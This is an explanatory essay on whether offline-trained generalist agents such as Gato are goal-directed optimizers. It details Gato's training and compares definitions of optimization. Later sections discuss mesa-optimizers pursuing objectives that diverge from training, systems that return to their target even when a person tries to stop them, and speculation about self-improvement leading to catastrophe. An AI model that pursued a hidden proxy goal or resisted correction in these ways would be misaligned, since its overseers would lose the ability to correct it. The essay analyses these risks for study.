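# Are generalist transformer agents trained offline goal-directed optimizers?

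## How a generalist transformer agent is trained and run

A generalist transformer agent is a single neural network that, with the same weights, can produce button presses for a video game, motor commands for a robot arm, or the words of a reply. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Like a language model in its first stage of training, it learns by predicting the next item in recorded sequences. The best-known example is Gato, which the AI laboratory DeepMind announced in May 2022. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) reported that Gato could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm, all with one set of weights.

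Gato's release started a dispute over how to classify such systems. Some see it as an early goal-directed agent, meaning that people predict its behavior well by assuming it is trying to bring about some outcome. Others think it only reproduces the behavior of other agents that did have goals. A stronger claim is that the network is an optimizer, meaning that it searches among options for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. Part of the disagreement comes from mistaken accounts of Gato's training, even though the details are public.

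### Imitation and reinforcement

A policy is the rule that turns what an agent has observed into its next action. In Gato and similar agents, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment supplies a number called the reward, and training makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward. The total reward collected in one episode, such as a game of Pong, is the return. Behavioral cloning uses supervised learning, without a reward, to raise the probability of actions recorded from a source agent, which may be a person or another program. If a recorded Pong player moves the paddle up and misses the ball, behavioral cloning makes that move more likely in that situation because the player did it, whereas reinforcement learning would tend to make it less likely.

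Offline training means training on a fixed set of recordings, without acting in the environment. Behavioral cloning usually works this way, but so does offline reinforcement learning, which uses the rewards stored in the recordings to favor some recorded actions over others. An agent trained offline may therefore have learned from reward or not. Gato was trained offline with purely supervised learning. Reed and colleagues write that they chose this for simplicity and could in principle have used reinforcement learning. Cloning also has a practical advantage. *Pixels to Play* (2025), a paper on game-playing agents, explains that reinforcement learning on a video game requires instrumenting the game to extract a score or a win, which typically limits the approach to one game at a time.

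### Turning everything into tokens

A language-model transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are integers from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Gato uses this kind of transformer, so all its data had to be written as one flat sequence.

SentencePiece, a standard tool, splits text into subwords and gives each a number from 0 to 31,999. A button press is already a small integer, between 0 and 1,023, and stays one. An image becomes a sequence of 16-by-16-pixel patches, ordered left to right and top to bottom.

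Continuous quantities such as joint angles and torques need rounding. Observed values first pass through a logarithmic compression,

$$F(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\log(\mu|x| + 1)}{\log(M\mu + 1)}, \qquad \mu = 100,\; M = 256,$$

which keeps fine distinctions near zero and gives up some among large values. The result, clipped to the range from −1 to 1, falls into one of 1,024 equal bins, and the bin number plus 32,000 is the token. Actions skip the compression, since all of Gato's environments already define them between −1 and 1. A torque of 0.5 lands in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768.

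The network converts every token into a vector. The vectors for text, numbers and actions come from a lookup table. Image patches have no entry in the vocabulary, so a small convolutional network (one ResNet block) computes their vectors from the pixels.

Each timestep of an episode then has the same layout: first the observation, consisting of *k* text tokens, *m* image patches and *n* numerical values, then a separator, then *A* action tokens. An episode of *T* timesteps has

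$$L = T\,(k + m + n + 1 + A)$$

tokens in all. This formula, from the paper's appendix, has no slot for a reward or a return. That matters because online discussions often call Gato a Decision Transformer. The Decision Transformer is an earlier design that works by return conditioning: the network receives a target return as input and produces actions typical of episodes with that return. The base version of Gato has no such input, and nobody can ask it for a high score by typing one in. The label has some excuse. Reed and colleagues themselves list Decision Transformers among the closest related architectures, and in one side experiment, a fine-tuning run on robot stacking data, they did condition on the normalized return of the episode.

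The model is a standard transformer decoder with 24 layers and about 1.2 billion parameters. Its prediction at each position can draw only on earlier tokens. Reed and colleagues kept it to this size so that it could control a real robot in real time. Its context window, the most it can process at once, is 1,024 tokens. They attribute this limit mainly to self-attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, because its computational demands grow with the square of the sequence length.

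### The loss

Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the following quantity over a batch *B* of sequences:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, B) = -\sum_{b=1}^{|B|}\sum_{l=1}^{L} m(b,l)\,\log p_\theta\!\left(s^{(b)}_l \mid s^{(b)}_1, \dots, s^{(b)}_{l-1}\right)$$

Here *s* with index *l* is the token at position *l* of sequence *b*, and *p* is the probability the network assigns to that token given all the tokens before it. The mask *m* equals 1 if the token is text or a recorded action, and 0 otherwise. If the network assigns probability 0.9 to the button that the source agent pressed, that position adds about 0.1 to the loss. At probability 0.01, it adds about 4.6.

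The mask excludes images, joint angles and all other nontextual observations from the prediction targets. *A Generalist Agent*, DeepMind's 2022 website announcement, states that Gato predicts only action and text targets. Observations are still part of the input and influence which action the network outputs, but training does not reward the network for predicting the next frame of a game. It may still learn something about how a game unfolds if that helps it predict the source agent's moves.

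The loss has no term for an action's consequences, such as a reward or a later state of the world. Within the training set, a recorded button press that lost a life counts exactly as much as one that won a point. The network also does not act in any environment while it trains, so its own mistakes have no consequences that could affect training.

Reed and colleagues did not report the loss on held-out data because, according to the paper's model card, it did not correlate well with episode return on the held-out tasks. This suggests that better prediction does not reliably mean better performance. The likely reason is that the loss averages over every moment in a game, while only a few moments matter much to the outcome. The remark covers only held-out tasks and includes no figures, but a weak correlation is what one would expect from an objective that measures resemblance to the training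 data.

### The recordings and the return filter

Gato's 604 tasks consist of 596 control tasks and eight datasets of text or of images with text. The control tasks make up 85.3% of the training sequences by sampling weight. The weights are far from proportional to the amount of data. Two randomized versions of the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of tasks that involve moving simulated bodies, supply about 1.1 trillion of the 1.5 trillion control tokens but together get only 6% of the sampling weight.

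Most of the control data comes from reinforcement-learning agents, recorded during their training. For each Atari game, an agent of a type called Muesli trained for 200 million steps, and the DeepMind team kept a random sample of about 20,000 of its episodes. But in BabyAI, where an agent follows written instructions in a grid world, a scripted bot with access to hidden information produced the data by executing optimal solutions, and for four simulated arm tasks, the source agent had learned from human demonstrations.

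An agent that is still learning plays badly at first, so a random sample of its episodes contains a lot of poor play. Reed and colleagues found it effective to keep only episodes whose return reached at least 80% of the "expert return", their term for the best sustained performance of the source agent. They slide a window of *W* consecutive episodes along the recordings for a task and take the highest average:

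$$R_{\text{expert}} = \max_{j}\; \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=j}^{j+W-1} R_i$$

where *R* with index *i* is the return of episode *i*. The window covers a tenth of the episodes, or 1,000 if that is fewer. For the real robot the rule was simpler: only episodes that ended with a successful stack went in.

The filter seems to have removed most of the Atari episodes. Recording 20,000 episodes for each of 51 games would give about a million, but the dataset table lists 63,400. Reed and colleagues do not explain the gap, so attributing it to the filter is an inference, though a natural one, since the recorded and listed numbers agree for BabyAI, which used an optimal bot.

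Reward affects Gato's training through the filter, which uses it to select the episodes that the network imitates. Reward is not used after that, and the loss does not train Gato to maximize it.

### The prompt

Many tasks within one domain share the same body, observation format and set of commands. A simulated arm in front of a table might need to open a drawer or push a block, and the network's input includes no task label to distinguish the two.

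Reed and colleagues used examples to show the network which task to perform. In 25% of the training sequences, they put a piece of another episode in front, from the same source agent on the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode, where the finished state is often visible, and Reed and colleagues describe using them as a form of goal conditioning. The other half came from random points in the episode. At run time, an operator supplies a successful demonstration of the desired task, by default its first 1,024 tokens, and the network continues from there.

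The demonstration also guards against a problem specific to networks that take their own past actions as input. In the recordings, an action is evidence about which task the source agent was doing. When the network generates the actions itself, it can treat an early mistake as the same kind of evidence and may go on to carry out the wrong task. Reed and colleagues, following earlier work by Ortega and others, call this self-delusion. A demonstration at the start makes the task clear before the network can make a mistake.

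The prompt's contribution in practice is less clear. A prompt of 1,024 tokens fills the entire window, so it begins to slide out as soon as the episode starts. The DeepMind team added a memory mechanism only at run time, which presumably preserves some trace of the prompt. In preliminary experiments, different ways of building the prompt led to very similar performance. A later, similar agent, JAT, used no prompts and still did well on most of its tasks, which suggests that the observations alone often identify the task.

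### One Atari timestep

The appendix's worked example uses a frame of 80 by 64 pixels; the paper's text does not give the size of its Atari frames. Cutting the frame into 16-pixel squares produces five columns and four rows, or 20 patches. The ResNet block turns each patch into a vector and adds a code for its row and column, so that the network can distinguish the top of the screen from the bottom. The separator follows, so the frame adds 21 tokens to the sequence, after the prompt and the tokens from earlier in the game.

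The transformer processes the sequence once and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then samples one token according to these probabilities. An Atari action needs only one token, an integer that stands for a joystick and button command. The program decodes the token and sends the command to the game, which advances and returns a new frame. The sampled action stays in the sequence as token 22, and the process repeats.

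In training, the same 22 tokens come from a recording, and only the last one counts toward the loss because the mask zeroes the loss terms for the 20 patches and the separator.

At 22 tokens per timestep, Gato's window would hold about 46 timesteps, but the real number is probably lower. Reed and colleagues mention that some image observations take more than a hundred tokens, and a comparison in the JAT paper implies that the window covers about 13 timesteps of Atari. So the network chooses each action using only the very recent past.

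When an action has several parts, such as the torques of several joints, the program samples them one at a time, each conditioned on the ones before. This was too slow for the real robot, so the DeepMind team cut the context length to 1 and sampled all the parts of an action at once to stay close to 20 commands a second. No separate program in the loop tries out candidate actions, compares where they lead, or looks up the score. Anything like that would have to happen inside the network's single pass.

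### How well it works

Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated task in its training data and scored the results on a scale from 0, for random actions, to 100, for the source agent. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 tasks. The paper gives the total as "out of 604", but eight of those are text and image datasets that have no such score. Average scores vary widely between domains.

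| Domain | Source agent | Sampling weight | Gato's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, instructions in a grid world | scripted bot | 9.06% | 93.2 |
| DM Lab, 3D navigation | IMPALA | 9.35% | 91.4 |
| Meta-World, simulated robot arm | MPO | 8.96% | 87.0 |
| Sokoban, box-pushing puzzles | Muesli | 1.33% | 68.0 |
| DM Control Suite, from physical state | D4PG | 4.62% | 63.6 |
| Procgen, randomly generated games | R2D2 | 5.34% | 60.8 |
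| Atari, 51 games | Muesli | 9.5% | 30.9 |
| DM Control Suite, from images | MPO | 7.07% | 26.3 |

On Atari, Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 games, and more than doubled it in 11 of them. Its average of only 31 is consistent with this because the source agents beat the average human in most of the games, often by a wide margin. When the team trained the same architecture on Atari data alone, it surpassed the average human in 44 games, and in the other seven the source agents were also below human level. This suggests that Gato did worse because its limited capacity was spread over too many tasks, not because it learned by imitation.

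Using a real robot arm, Gato stacked blocks with shapes that were not in its training data about as often as an earlier network trained for that one task by filtered behavioral cloning.

The network was weaker at language. Reed and colleagues call its dialogue and captioning rudimentary and note that its replies were often superficial or factually wrong. Its three captions for one photograph described a group of people next to a big horse, a tan horse holding a piece of cloth, and two horses lying in the dirt.

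The team also compared three sizes of the network, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. For the same number of training tokens, the larger networks came closer to the source agents' performance. Because of this result, many people in 2022 expected that scaling alone would make such agents much more capable.

### Agents trained the same way since then

In *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) released JAT, the closest successor to Gato, with all its data and code. JAT is more than six times smaller than Gato and learns by plain behavioral cloning. Each timestep takes only two positions in the sequence, one for the observation and one for the action, so the window reaches much further back. Across its control tasks, JAT scored 65.8% of its source agents' level, averaging only the middle half of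 the scores. Its plain average was 31.1% on Atari, against Gato's 30.9%, and 62.8% on Meta-World, against Gato's 87.0%, but Gallouédec and colleagues advise great caution with these comparisons because they had to estimate the reference scores.

JAT differs from Gato in two respects that bear on the dispute. Its input includes the reward received at each step. This is still not return conditioning, because nobody sets a target: the rewards are a record of what has happened. And JAT does learn to predict observations. Its loss for control tasks is

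$$\mathcal{L} = \kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}} + (1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}},$$

with a weight κ on predicting the next observation. In a test on six tasks, a very small weight (κ = 0.005) raised the score from 94.5% to 99.1% of the source agents' level, while a weight of 0.5 got in the way. Some practice at forecasting the environment thus seems to help imitation, at least on those six tasks. Gallouédec and colleagues describe the model's main task as predicting the actions that maximize future reward. That is a slip of a kind common in this literature. The action part of the loss compares the output with what the source agent did, and whether those actions maximized anything depends on the source agent.

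Robotics took up the approach on a larger scale. *M²-VLA* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, lists Gato beside the robot model RT-2 among the notable works in a shift from task-specific engineering to large-scale imitation learning. Today's standard design is the vision-language-action model: developers take a network that already handles images and text and train it further to output robot commands. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, writes the policy as a conditional probability of the next *k* actions,

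$$p(a_{t+1:t+k} \mid o_t, l),$$

given the current observation *o* and an optional instruction *l*. This is Gato's scheme with an instruction where the demonstration used to be, and with several actions at a time. The recordings are similarly bare. A demonstration in *RoboCasa365* (2026), a simulation framework for household-scale robot training, consists of the instruction, the position of the robot and its gripper, images from three cameras and the actions. Reward is not on the list.

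π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence, is the most instructive of the current robot models. Its network has about five billion parameters and was trained to maximize an approximation of the probability of recorded actions (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). The Gato team threw out bad episodes, but the π0.7 team kept many of them and added labels. The labels on each training example can include the episode's length, a human grade for its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. At run time, the operators always ask for quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only the fastest 15% of episodes reached. This method closely resembles return conditioning, with human grades in place of the return. When the team removed the labels, performance fell on all the tasks they tested.

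Some of π0.7's training data comes from earlier models that were each trained with reinforcement learning to specialize in a single task, such as making espresso or folding laundry. In the company's own evaluation, π0.7 matched these specialists and was faster than they were at laundry and box building. π0.7 and Gato both learned only by imitation, but some of the behavior they imitated had been learned through reinforcement learning.

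Some newer robot systems also predict future images, while Gato predicts only actions and text. *WLA³* (2026) describes a parallel line of work that gives generalist policies world models, which predict how the scene will change. In several of these designs, one system predicts both future video and actions. π0.7 instead uses a separate image generator to produce a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and the policy receives that picture as part of its prompt. Claims about these systems therefore can't rest on Gato's inability to forecast images.

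Imitation alone has been pushed furthest in video games. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 8,300 hours of human play and claim that it plays a variety of 3D games at a level competitive with humans. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used 40,000 hours of public video from over 1,000 games. Ordinary gameplay videos do not show which buttons the player pressed, so the team looked for videos where the player had added an on-screen picture of the gamepad, and trained a separate network to read the inputs from it. That network identified the buttons correctly in 96% of frames. The team also removed stretches in which the player mostly did nothing, because otherwise the policy learned to do nothing too often.

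Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, trained a policy called Script2Play without recordings of human play. A language-model agent wrote small games and, for each one, a scripted teacher that could read the game's internal state. A checking program kept only the episodes in which the teacher completed the instructed task, much as Gato's filter kept only high-return episodes. Script2Play started from an existing four-billion-parameter model for images and text and trained on 150 hours of these episodes. It succeeded 69.6% of the time on OpenHA, a set of Minecraft tasks, compared with 64.5% for the best earlier game policy, which was trained on roughly 22,000 hours of human play and some reinforcement learning. General-purpose commercial models without any such game training scored between 68.9% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 82.7% (Gemini 4 Argon).

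Script2Play and NitroGen both act on only the current frame. Magne and colleagues tried giving their network more past frames and found no benefit. A policy of this kind has no memory between decisions, and each batch of actions covers a fraction of a second, so the policy has to work out any longer plan again at each decision from what is on the screen.

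## What it would mean for such an agent to be an optimizer

Many people would call a network like Gato an optimizer if it computed a plan within a single forward pass. Some already call it one because it plays games well, or because an optimization algorithm produced it. These three claims need different evidence.

### Three places where optimization can occur

Optimization pressure is any process that makes outcomes that score high on some measure more likely. Two such processes acted on Gato before anyone ran it, and the network itself may contain a third.

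One optimizer is the training algorithm, which searches through possible settings of 1.2 billion weights for those that give low prediction error on the recordings. This search ends when training ends, since the weights stay fixed afterwards.

Most of the source agents learned from reward, so their recordings contain far more high-scoring sequences of button presses than random play would produce. DeepMind's return filter raised the proportion further. A network that copies these recordings closely will score well too, whether or not anything inside it represents a score.

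The third possible place for optimization is the finished network as it runs. The dispute is mostly about whether this network, in going from a screen image to a button press, compares options by how well they serve some outcome.

Arguments about whether a network is an optimizer often confuse the network with the algorithm that trained it. Gradient descent is an optimizer, but the network it produces need not be one. Likewise, Gato could be an optimizer even though its loss contains no reward. The loss is the measure that the training algorithm uses, and a network could in principle lower it through any sort of computation, including a search for winning moves.

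### Search inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines "optimizer" in the stricter sense. Under its definition, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Both the search and the explicit objective are necessary, so a system that stores a target but never compares candidates does not qualify.

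Whether an agent is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, and good results are not enough to establish it. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but does no optimizing itself. Its designer did the search for something that would hold the water in.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls a trained network that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer, a word coined as the opposite of "meta-optimizer". It calls the training algorithm the base optimizer and the measure that algorithm uses the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever the network's own search uses to rank its candidates. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective directly. It emerges because it produced good performance in training, so it may differ from the base objective. In the paper's example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where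 every door is red. An agent that searches for ways to reach red things would do equally well there, and the difference would show only in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

In that example the base objective is a reward, which a mesa-objective could match exactly, but Gato's base objective is prediction error over tokens. If Gato were a mesa-optimizer, its mesa-objective might be to win the current game or finish the task in the prompt, neither of which appears in the loss. It might also be to find the token that best fits the recordings, which would make Gato a fairly harmless optimizer. Calling Gato a mesa-optimizer is therefore not very informative without specifying its mesa-objective.

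The term means that the network's own computation includes an optimization procedure, not that the network contains a separate agent. TreeQN, a game-playing network that Hubinger and colleagues cite, illustrates this. Its designers built a tree search over predicted future states into the network's computation, and a sufficiently flexible network might learn something similar by itself.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger defended defining optimizers by their internal structure, even though behavior is much easier to observe. Two networks can behave identically throughout training although one searches for ways to reach an objective and the other applies a collection of heuristics. He worries about new situations, where the two may behave very differently. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behavior and that researchers know little about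 the insides of networks, so a behavioral definition might be easier to reason with. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent selects mostly on behavior, but replied that when several kinds of network fit the training data equally well, we can't tell from behavior in training which kind we got. Which kind we get depends on which internal structures the training process tends to favor.

The definition addresses the right problem, but it is hard to apply. It also assumes that search leads to coherent pursuit of an objective. Hubinger and colleagues expect this, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for it.

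### Predictability from a goal

A looser family of definitions, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, ignores the internals. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict the moves of a chess computer. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of nature to trace the machine's electrical state forward. From the design stance, one follows the program and assumes that it works as designed. From the intentional stance, one assumes that the machine has certain information and goals, and works out the most rational move. The best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict in the first two ways, so a human opponent did best to treat the machine like an intelligent player.

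In 1971 Dennett called the choice of stance pragmatic and neither right nor wrong in itself. He went further in *True Believers* (1981), arguing that any system whose behavior is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. He applied the stance to people, clams and, more modestly, thermostats. On this view, a thermostat turns off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough.

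Many readers think it goes too far to say that a thermostat has a goal. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a way to exclude thermostats, which it calls the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single physiological explanation covers just those cases. Attributing a goal to the animal is justified because the goal unites them. A thermostat seems to fail this test, because one simple mechanism explains every time it switches on or off.

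MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. A system's decisions are goal-directed toward a utility function, meaning a score for outcomes, to the extent that one predicts them well by supposing that they optimize it. The measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

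Here π is the policy under study, *D* is one of its decisions, Pa is what the policy observes before deciding, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of available actions. The candidates for π-maxent are models of a goal-seeker at every level of competence. For each average utility that a policy could attain, the model is the most random policy that attains it. The formula measures how much better the best of these models predicts the real policy than a uniform random guess does.

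Suppose an agent has two actions, one of which reaches a goal worth +1 while the other leads to an outcome worth −1. The agent takes the goal-reaching action 90% of the time. For a single decision, the model goal-seekers choose that action with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}},$$

where β is a competence setting: 0 gives coin-flipping and infinity gives perfect play. The best fit is the setting that also yields 90%, which is β = ln 3, or about 1.10. The average log-probability that this model assigns to the agent's actual choices is

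$$0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx -0.325,$$

compared with ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693 for a coin flip. The difference is about 0.37 nats per choice, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. After ten such choices, the record typically favors goal-seeking over coin-flipping by about 40 to 1. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time, as in the worked example by MacDermott and colleagues, scores 0.19, and one that never misses scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

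The score doesn't depend on how the agent chose its actions. A planner that predicts where each action leads and a lookup table that lists the same actions with the same probabilities both score 0.37. So a perfect copy of a source agent gets the same score as the source agent in the same environment. On this definition, Gato could be goal-directed even if it only imitates.

Some properties of MEG are less intuitive. An agent that avoids the goal 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because its behavior is equally far from accidental. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score. Easy goals yield lower scores. In a small gridworld with a cliff, the score of an optimal policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to four. More policies reach a wide goal by luck, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

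The choice of outcomes matters even more. If the utility function may refer to the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about the bottle cap, which is ideally suited to the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. For Gato, a meaningful score would have to use utility functions over states of the game or the robot's table, not over button presses. Computing it would also require running various policies in the environment, because recordings of Gato's play are not enough. This may be infeasible outside small test worlds.

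MEG's baseline is also a problem here, because it compares goal-seeking with random choice. In Gato's case, the serious rival to goal-seeking is the hypothesis that the network does what its source agent would have done. That hypothesis also predicts Gato's play far better than chance, so a high MEG score can't decide between the two. Testing them requires situations where they predict different moves, such as a position in which the source agent habitually blundered.

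Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a related objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that the goal of winning a tennis match is hard to distinguish from the goal of winning it by a certain margin or within a certain time, because in ordinary play these goals predict nearly the same strokes. They conclude that a score of this kind measures how well a formal model fits a system, and that goal-directedness has no objective measure. I find another of their examples less convincing than they do. In a maze with no cheese, random wandering is as good a way to get cheese as any other, so MEG is 0 for every mouse. But MacDermott and colleagues present MEG as a measure of evidence, and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

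Low scores are also ambiguous. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks the ability, not because it lacks the goal. It proposes testing capability separately and examining the network's internal representations alongside its behavior. Gato's low average score on Atari could reflect a lack of either the ability or the goal.

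### Return to a target despite disturbances

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, and that keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way. This definition doesn't depend on the system's internals or on an observer's predictions.

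His first example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, later steps correct it and the program still reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or return nonsense. A ball in a valley also qualifies, since it rolls back to the bottom after a push. A satellite does not, because a push moves it into a new orbit, where it stays. The bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because nothing brings a water molecule back once it is outside the bottle.

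The definition applies to a whole physical system, including both the thing that changes and whatever changes it. Flint then compares such systems by their robustness, duality and retargetability. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is whether one can separate an engine from the object it acts on, as one can with a robot and the vase it moves but not with a growing tree. Retargetability is whether a tiny change, such as new values in a few memory cells, would send the system to a different target while leaving it just as robust.

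Flint's definition is a matter of degree, so it gives fewer yes-or-no verdicts than the search definition. It also differs from optimization power, an idea Flint takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Optimization power concerns how improbable a good outcome would have been without an agent's influence, while Flint's definition concerns whether the system would still have reached that outcome after a disturbance. An agent that replays one memorized sequence of moves can produce a very improbable win and still fail Flint's test as soon as something unexpected happens.

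### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* separates two ways of arriving at a good action. A direct optimizer works on the situation in front of it. Given a situation *x* and a utility *U*, it computes

$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a U(a, x)$$

afresh each time, for example by building a tree of possible moves and following the branches. An amortized optimizer learns from a collection of situations and solutions beforehand. Training finds weights φ for a function *f*,

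$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i \ell\big(f_\phi(x_i),\, a_i\big),$$

and from then on the system just outputs *f*(*x*), in a single pass. The name comes from accounting: the cost of training is spread over all the later uses, each of which is cheap.

Gato's loss has the amortized form, with the source agent's actions as the solutions. Millidge counts essentially all supervised learning as amortized. He also includes reinforcement learning that trains a policy without planning, so amortized optimization can use either imitation or reward.

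With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best action, while an amortized one would produce the best possible estimate of the solutions in its data, which are only as good as their source. A direct chess program needs the rules and a lot of computing time, whereas an amortized one needs to be trained on millions of games. Many strong systems combine both methods. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used learned networks to suggest promising moves and a tree search to examine them.

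Although Gato's training is amortized, the trained network might still optimize directly. Millidge describes a mesa-optimizer as a direct optimizer that forms inside an amortized one because solving the problem on the spot was the best way to predict the answer. He is unsure how likely this is. He thinks a fixed number of computing steps per pass makes powerful search difficult, though a network could spread a search over several passes if each can leave information for the next.

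### Four systems compared

The definitions come apart even for simple machines.

| System | Searches internally for a represented objective | Predictable from a goal | Returns to a target after disturbances | Direct or amortized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | Yes, with its boiler and room | Neither: a fixed rule |
| Lookup table of expert chess moves | No | Yes, in the positions it lists | Only while play stays in those positions | Amortized, with no generalization |
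| Chess engine with tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes, over a wide range of positions | Direct, often with amortized parts |
| Gato | Unknown | Yes on many tasks, to varying degrees | Depends on the task and the disturbance | Amortized, with direct search inside it possible |

The thermostat stores a target temperature but has no candidates to compare, so it fails Hubinger and colleagues' definition. It does well on the others. If somebody opens a window, the boiler comes on and the temperature recovers, and turning the dial changes the target. With only two actions and no mistakes, it would score 0.69 nats per decision on MEG, well above the 90% agent, so MEG evidently does not measure sophistication. Decisions with more options do allow higher scores. A chess position with 30 legal moves, for example, allows up to 3.4 nats.

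The lookup table is the most useful case for thinking about Gato. In the positions it lists, an opponent should treat it exactly like the expert who supplied the moves and plan as if it wanted to win. Finding an entry is a kind of search, but for a matching position rather than a high-scoring move. If one move takes the game outside the table, the table has no move to play, while the engine continues as before. The engine is the only one of the four that clearly satisfies every definition.

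Gato lies somewhere between the table and the engine. It produces an action even in situations it has never encountered, which the table cannot do, and it has stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes, but nobody built a search procedure into it as they did with the engine. By Flint's definition, a feed-forward network that recognizes faces is an AI system but not an optimizing system, because it only turns an input into an output. Gato's network on its own is similar. When connected to a robot arm, however, it receives a new image after each action and can respond if someone moves a block, so the network, arm and tabletop together may form an optimizing system even if the network alone does not.

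One person can call Gato a glorified lookup table, another can call it goal-directed, and both can be right. Their disagreement is factual if they predict different behavior in some situation or different computations inside the network.

### Which definition matters for which worry

The behavioral definition is often enough for people who live or work with an agent. If a robot reliably acts as though it wants the cup on the shelf, people near it should plan accordingly, whatever is going on inside it. MacDermott and colleagues have this kind of use in mind when they propose that companies could track how goal-directed their systems are becoming. But MEG describes behavior only in the situations where it was measured, and the score can change in other situations.

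The search definition matters most for the fear that a system will competently pursue the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a network might run a powerful search its developers never intended, or that it might search for ways to achieve an objective that matched the training signal only during training. A collection of heuristics can also fail in a new situation, but there is less reason to expect its failures to lead toward a single outcome. Ruling out this danger for Gato would require evidence about its internals, or tests in which a system that searches would act differently from one that imitates.

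Flint's definition best fits worries about correction. A system that returns to its target after a wide range of disturbances may do the same when the disturbance is a person trying to stop it. It doesn't need a mesa-objective or even a brain to do this; a tree can grow back after someone cuts it down. But the basin of attraction must include the person's intervention, and a household thermostat's does not, because a thermostat that is switched off stays off.

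Whether an agent is a direct or an amortized optimizer affects how abruptly its behavior could change. Millidge argues that a planner with more computing time can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before, whereas an amortized agent is limited by its data and by how well its network generalizes. He therefore expects amortized agents to be safer, provided that no direct optimizer has formed inside them. A chess engine given an hour instead of a second may find a move that nobody has ever played, but Gato's operator has no setting for a longer search before each button press.

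## The view that the agent only imitates

The simplest interpretation of Gato's training is that the network does what its source agents did in similar situations, and that any goals belong to those agents. People who hold this view accept that Gato plays many games well but deny that it works out for itself how to reach an outcome.

### The dispute over planning

Much of the early argument took place in comment threads on an online forum in May 2022. One reader asked whether Gato would need anything more than training on program code and machine-learning papers to improve itself and cause a catastrophe. Another commenter predicted that such training would not be enough, arguing that Gato has no integrated world model that it can loop over to make new long-term plans, only a very large number of unconnected fragments of one.

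To loop over a world model, an agent predicts the result of a move, treats that result as the new situation, predicts again, and compares several such chains before acting. The commenter thought Gato also lacked the ability to turn useful means into goals. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player who sees that a key will open a door makes getting the key a goal. On the commenter's account, Gato would pick up the key only because its source agents did so in similar frames. The same reasoning explains the prediction about self-improvement. An agent seeks more ability if it infers that ability would help it reach its goal, and in this view Gato makes no such inference.

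In another thread, a skeptic similarly argued that Gato cannot simulate the results of various actions and use them to extend what it can do, and that it "just" does mimicry. Someone objected that Atari and block stacking require at least some planning. The skeptic answered that DeepMind had trained Gato on both, so its success there could come from copying moves.

Other readers asked why a transformer trained to predict tokens couldn't plan. The skeptic conceded that such a network could learn to plan but maintained that Gato had not, and expected planning learned this way to be very slow. One reader asked in what sense Gato had not already learned to plan, given so much practice at one-step prediction.

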